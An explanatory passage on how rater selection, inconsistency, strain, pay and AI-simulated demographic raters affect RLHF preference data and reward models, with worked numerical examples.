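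Many developers remove raters who often disagree with the majority, which can remove a whole point of view. Suppose 80 raters prefer direct answers 90% of the time, and another 20 prefer them only 20% of the time. Together they choose the direct answer in 76% of comparisons, which gives a Bradley–Terry reward gap of about 1.15. If the developer drops the 20, the share rises to 90% and the gap to about 2.2. The remaining data look cleaner, but the reward model now encodes a much stronger preference for directness, which a fifth of the original pool doesn't share. Coyne identifies such filtering as one way training comes to ignore minorities.

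Attention checks are a safer way to screen raters because they don't depend on taste. Meta gave new raters some tasks in which only one of four answers was relevant to the prompt. For example, a rater who asked for a school science essay might see one essay, a recipe, a joke and a cruise advertisement. The company removed people who failed twice, as well as raters who repeatedly wrote poor explanations or seemed to be using AI to write them. In all, it removed more than 350 people. Checking explanations helps catch people who click at random, but it could also count against careful raters who write poor English.

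Repeated questions show how much of a disagreement comes from the kind of inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues described. A developer can measure this by showing raters a few pairs again, some days later and with the answers in the opposite order. Suppose a pool splits 70 to 30, and each choice has the same chance, e, of being a slip. A rater then repeats her choice with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

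If raters make the same choice 82% of the time when asked again, the chance of a slip, e, is 10%, and the 70 to 30 split corresponds to a real division of 75 to 25. If they make the same choice only 58% of the time, e is 30%, and the whole split could come from slips by people who all prefer the same answer. The calculation assumes that slips are random and that raters don't remember their first choice. Even so, a developer can use a few repeated questions to judge whether it needs a fairer way to combine opinions or a clearer question.

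### Strain and pay

Tired raters probably make more random mistakes, which repeated questions can detect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who work under prolonged stress, or who read distressing material for hours, may also start to prefer replies that comfort and validate. If many raters shared this change, averaging their ratings would not remove it, as with the wording effects described earlier.

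Suppose 20% of judgements come from people under such strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. The overall share of judgements favouring that reply rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, perhaps from 50% to 53%. That adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the comforting reply by about 3.3.

Shared conditions also make a pool less informative than its size suggests. If n people work in the same group and their judgements have a correlation of ρ, the number of raters divided by

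1 + (n − 1)ρ

gives the number of independent raters who would provide equally precise results. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the pool is worth only about 48 independent people. With groups of 20, it would be worth about 345. This gives developers a reason to spread work across vendors and places, though it would not remove a bias that all the groups shared.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration and have no data from raters. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who review violent or abusive posts, with much less from people who compare chatbot answers. A company that records when each rater worked and what they had just read could still test the idea easily. It could show raters the same pairs of answers early and late in a shift, or before and after a batch of conversations about self-harm, and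 check whether their choices move towards comfort.

PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. For 1,500 people, that comes to roughly £15,750, or 23 pence per scored reply, before any platform fees. Meta's vendor paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Neither team tested whether pay affected the quality of its data, and the projects differ too much to answer that by comparing them. Paying by the hour at least doesn't reward raters for rushing.

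Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports of low wages, insecure contracts and little psychological support across the data industry. They argue that companies should treat these conditions as a matter of data quality as well as ethics. Raters who read about abuse all day deserve breaks and support whether or not the work makes their comparisons worse. The PRISM team also raises the fairness concern that the people whose feedback improves these systems don't usually share in the profits.

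### Simulated raters

Recruiting varied people is slow and costs much more than AI feedback. A developer could try to save money by telling a model to answer as, say, a Black woman with a college degree. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested how well this works, using 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three sets of English texts. Real people had rated on five-point scales how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite work emails were.

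The researchers compared the full spread of ratings because averages can hide disagreement. For one comment about abortion laws, four men all chose the second or third point on the offensiveness scale. Two of the four women chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle and one chose the maximum, but their average was the same as the men's. When a large Llama model answered as a man, its predicted ratings scored 0.91 out of 1 for similarity to the men's. When it answered as a woman, it put 84% of its prediction on "not offensive at all" and scored 0.67 for similarity to the women's.

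Without any description of a rater, the models tended to match White and college-educated raters best. Adding a description usually brought models with only the first stage of training closer to the group it named. Models with later training, like those in chatbots, moved closer to some groups and further from others. Telling these models to answer as a Black rater made them less similar to real Black raters, by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The second figure is equivalent to moving about 30% of the predicted ratings one point further from the truth.

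The models' errors look like stereotypes. Black raters rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but asking the models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, yet asking a model to answer as a woman raised its ratings by 0.039. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but demographic descriptions helped them no more than they helped smaller models.

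These were ratings of short texts, but a developer would more often want comparisons of chatbot answers. The team didn't test the largest commercial models or any language other than English, and it often had only a few human ratings per group for each text. A newer model might do better, but a developer would need real raters from each group to find out. GPT-4o's imitations of individual PRISM participants, described earlier, were also unreliable.

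Simulated raters are safer to use before the real ones start work. They can help find confusing instructions or pick out pairs of answers that seem likely to divide people, and mistakes at that stage do little harm. For the judgements themselves, Occhipinti and colleagues advise against using demographic descriptions in place of people recruited from the groups concerned.
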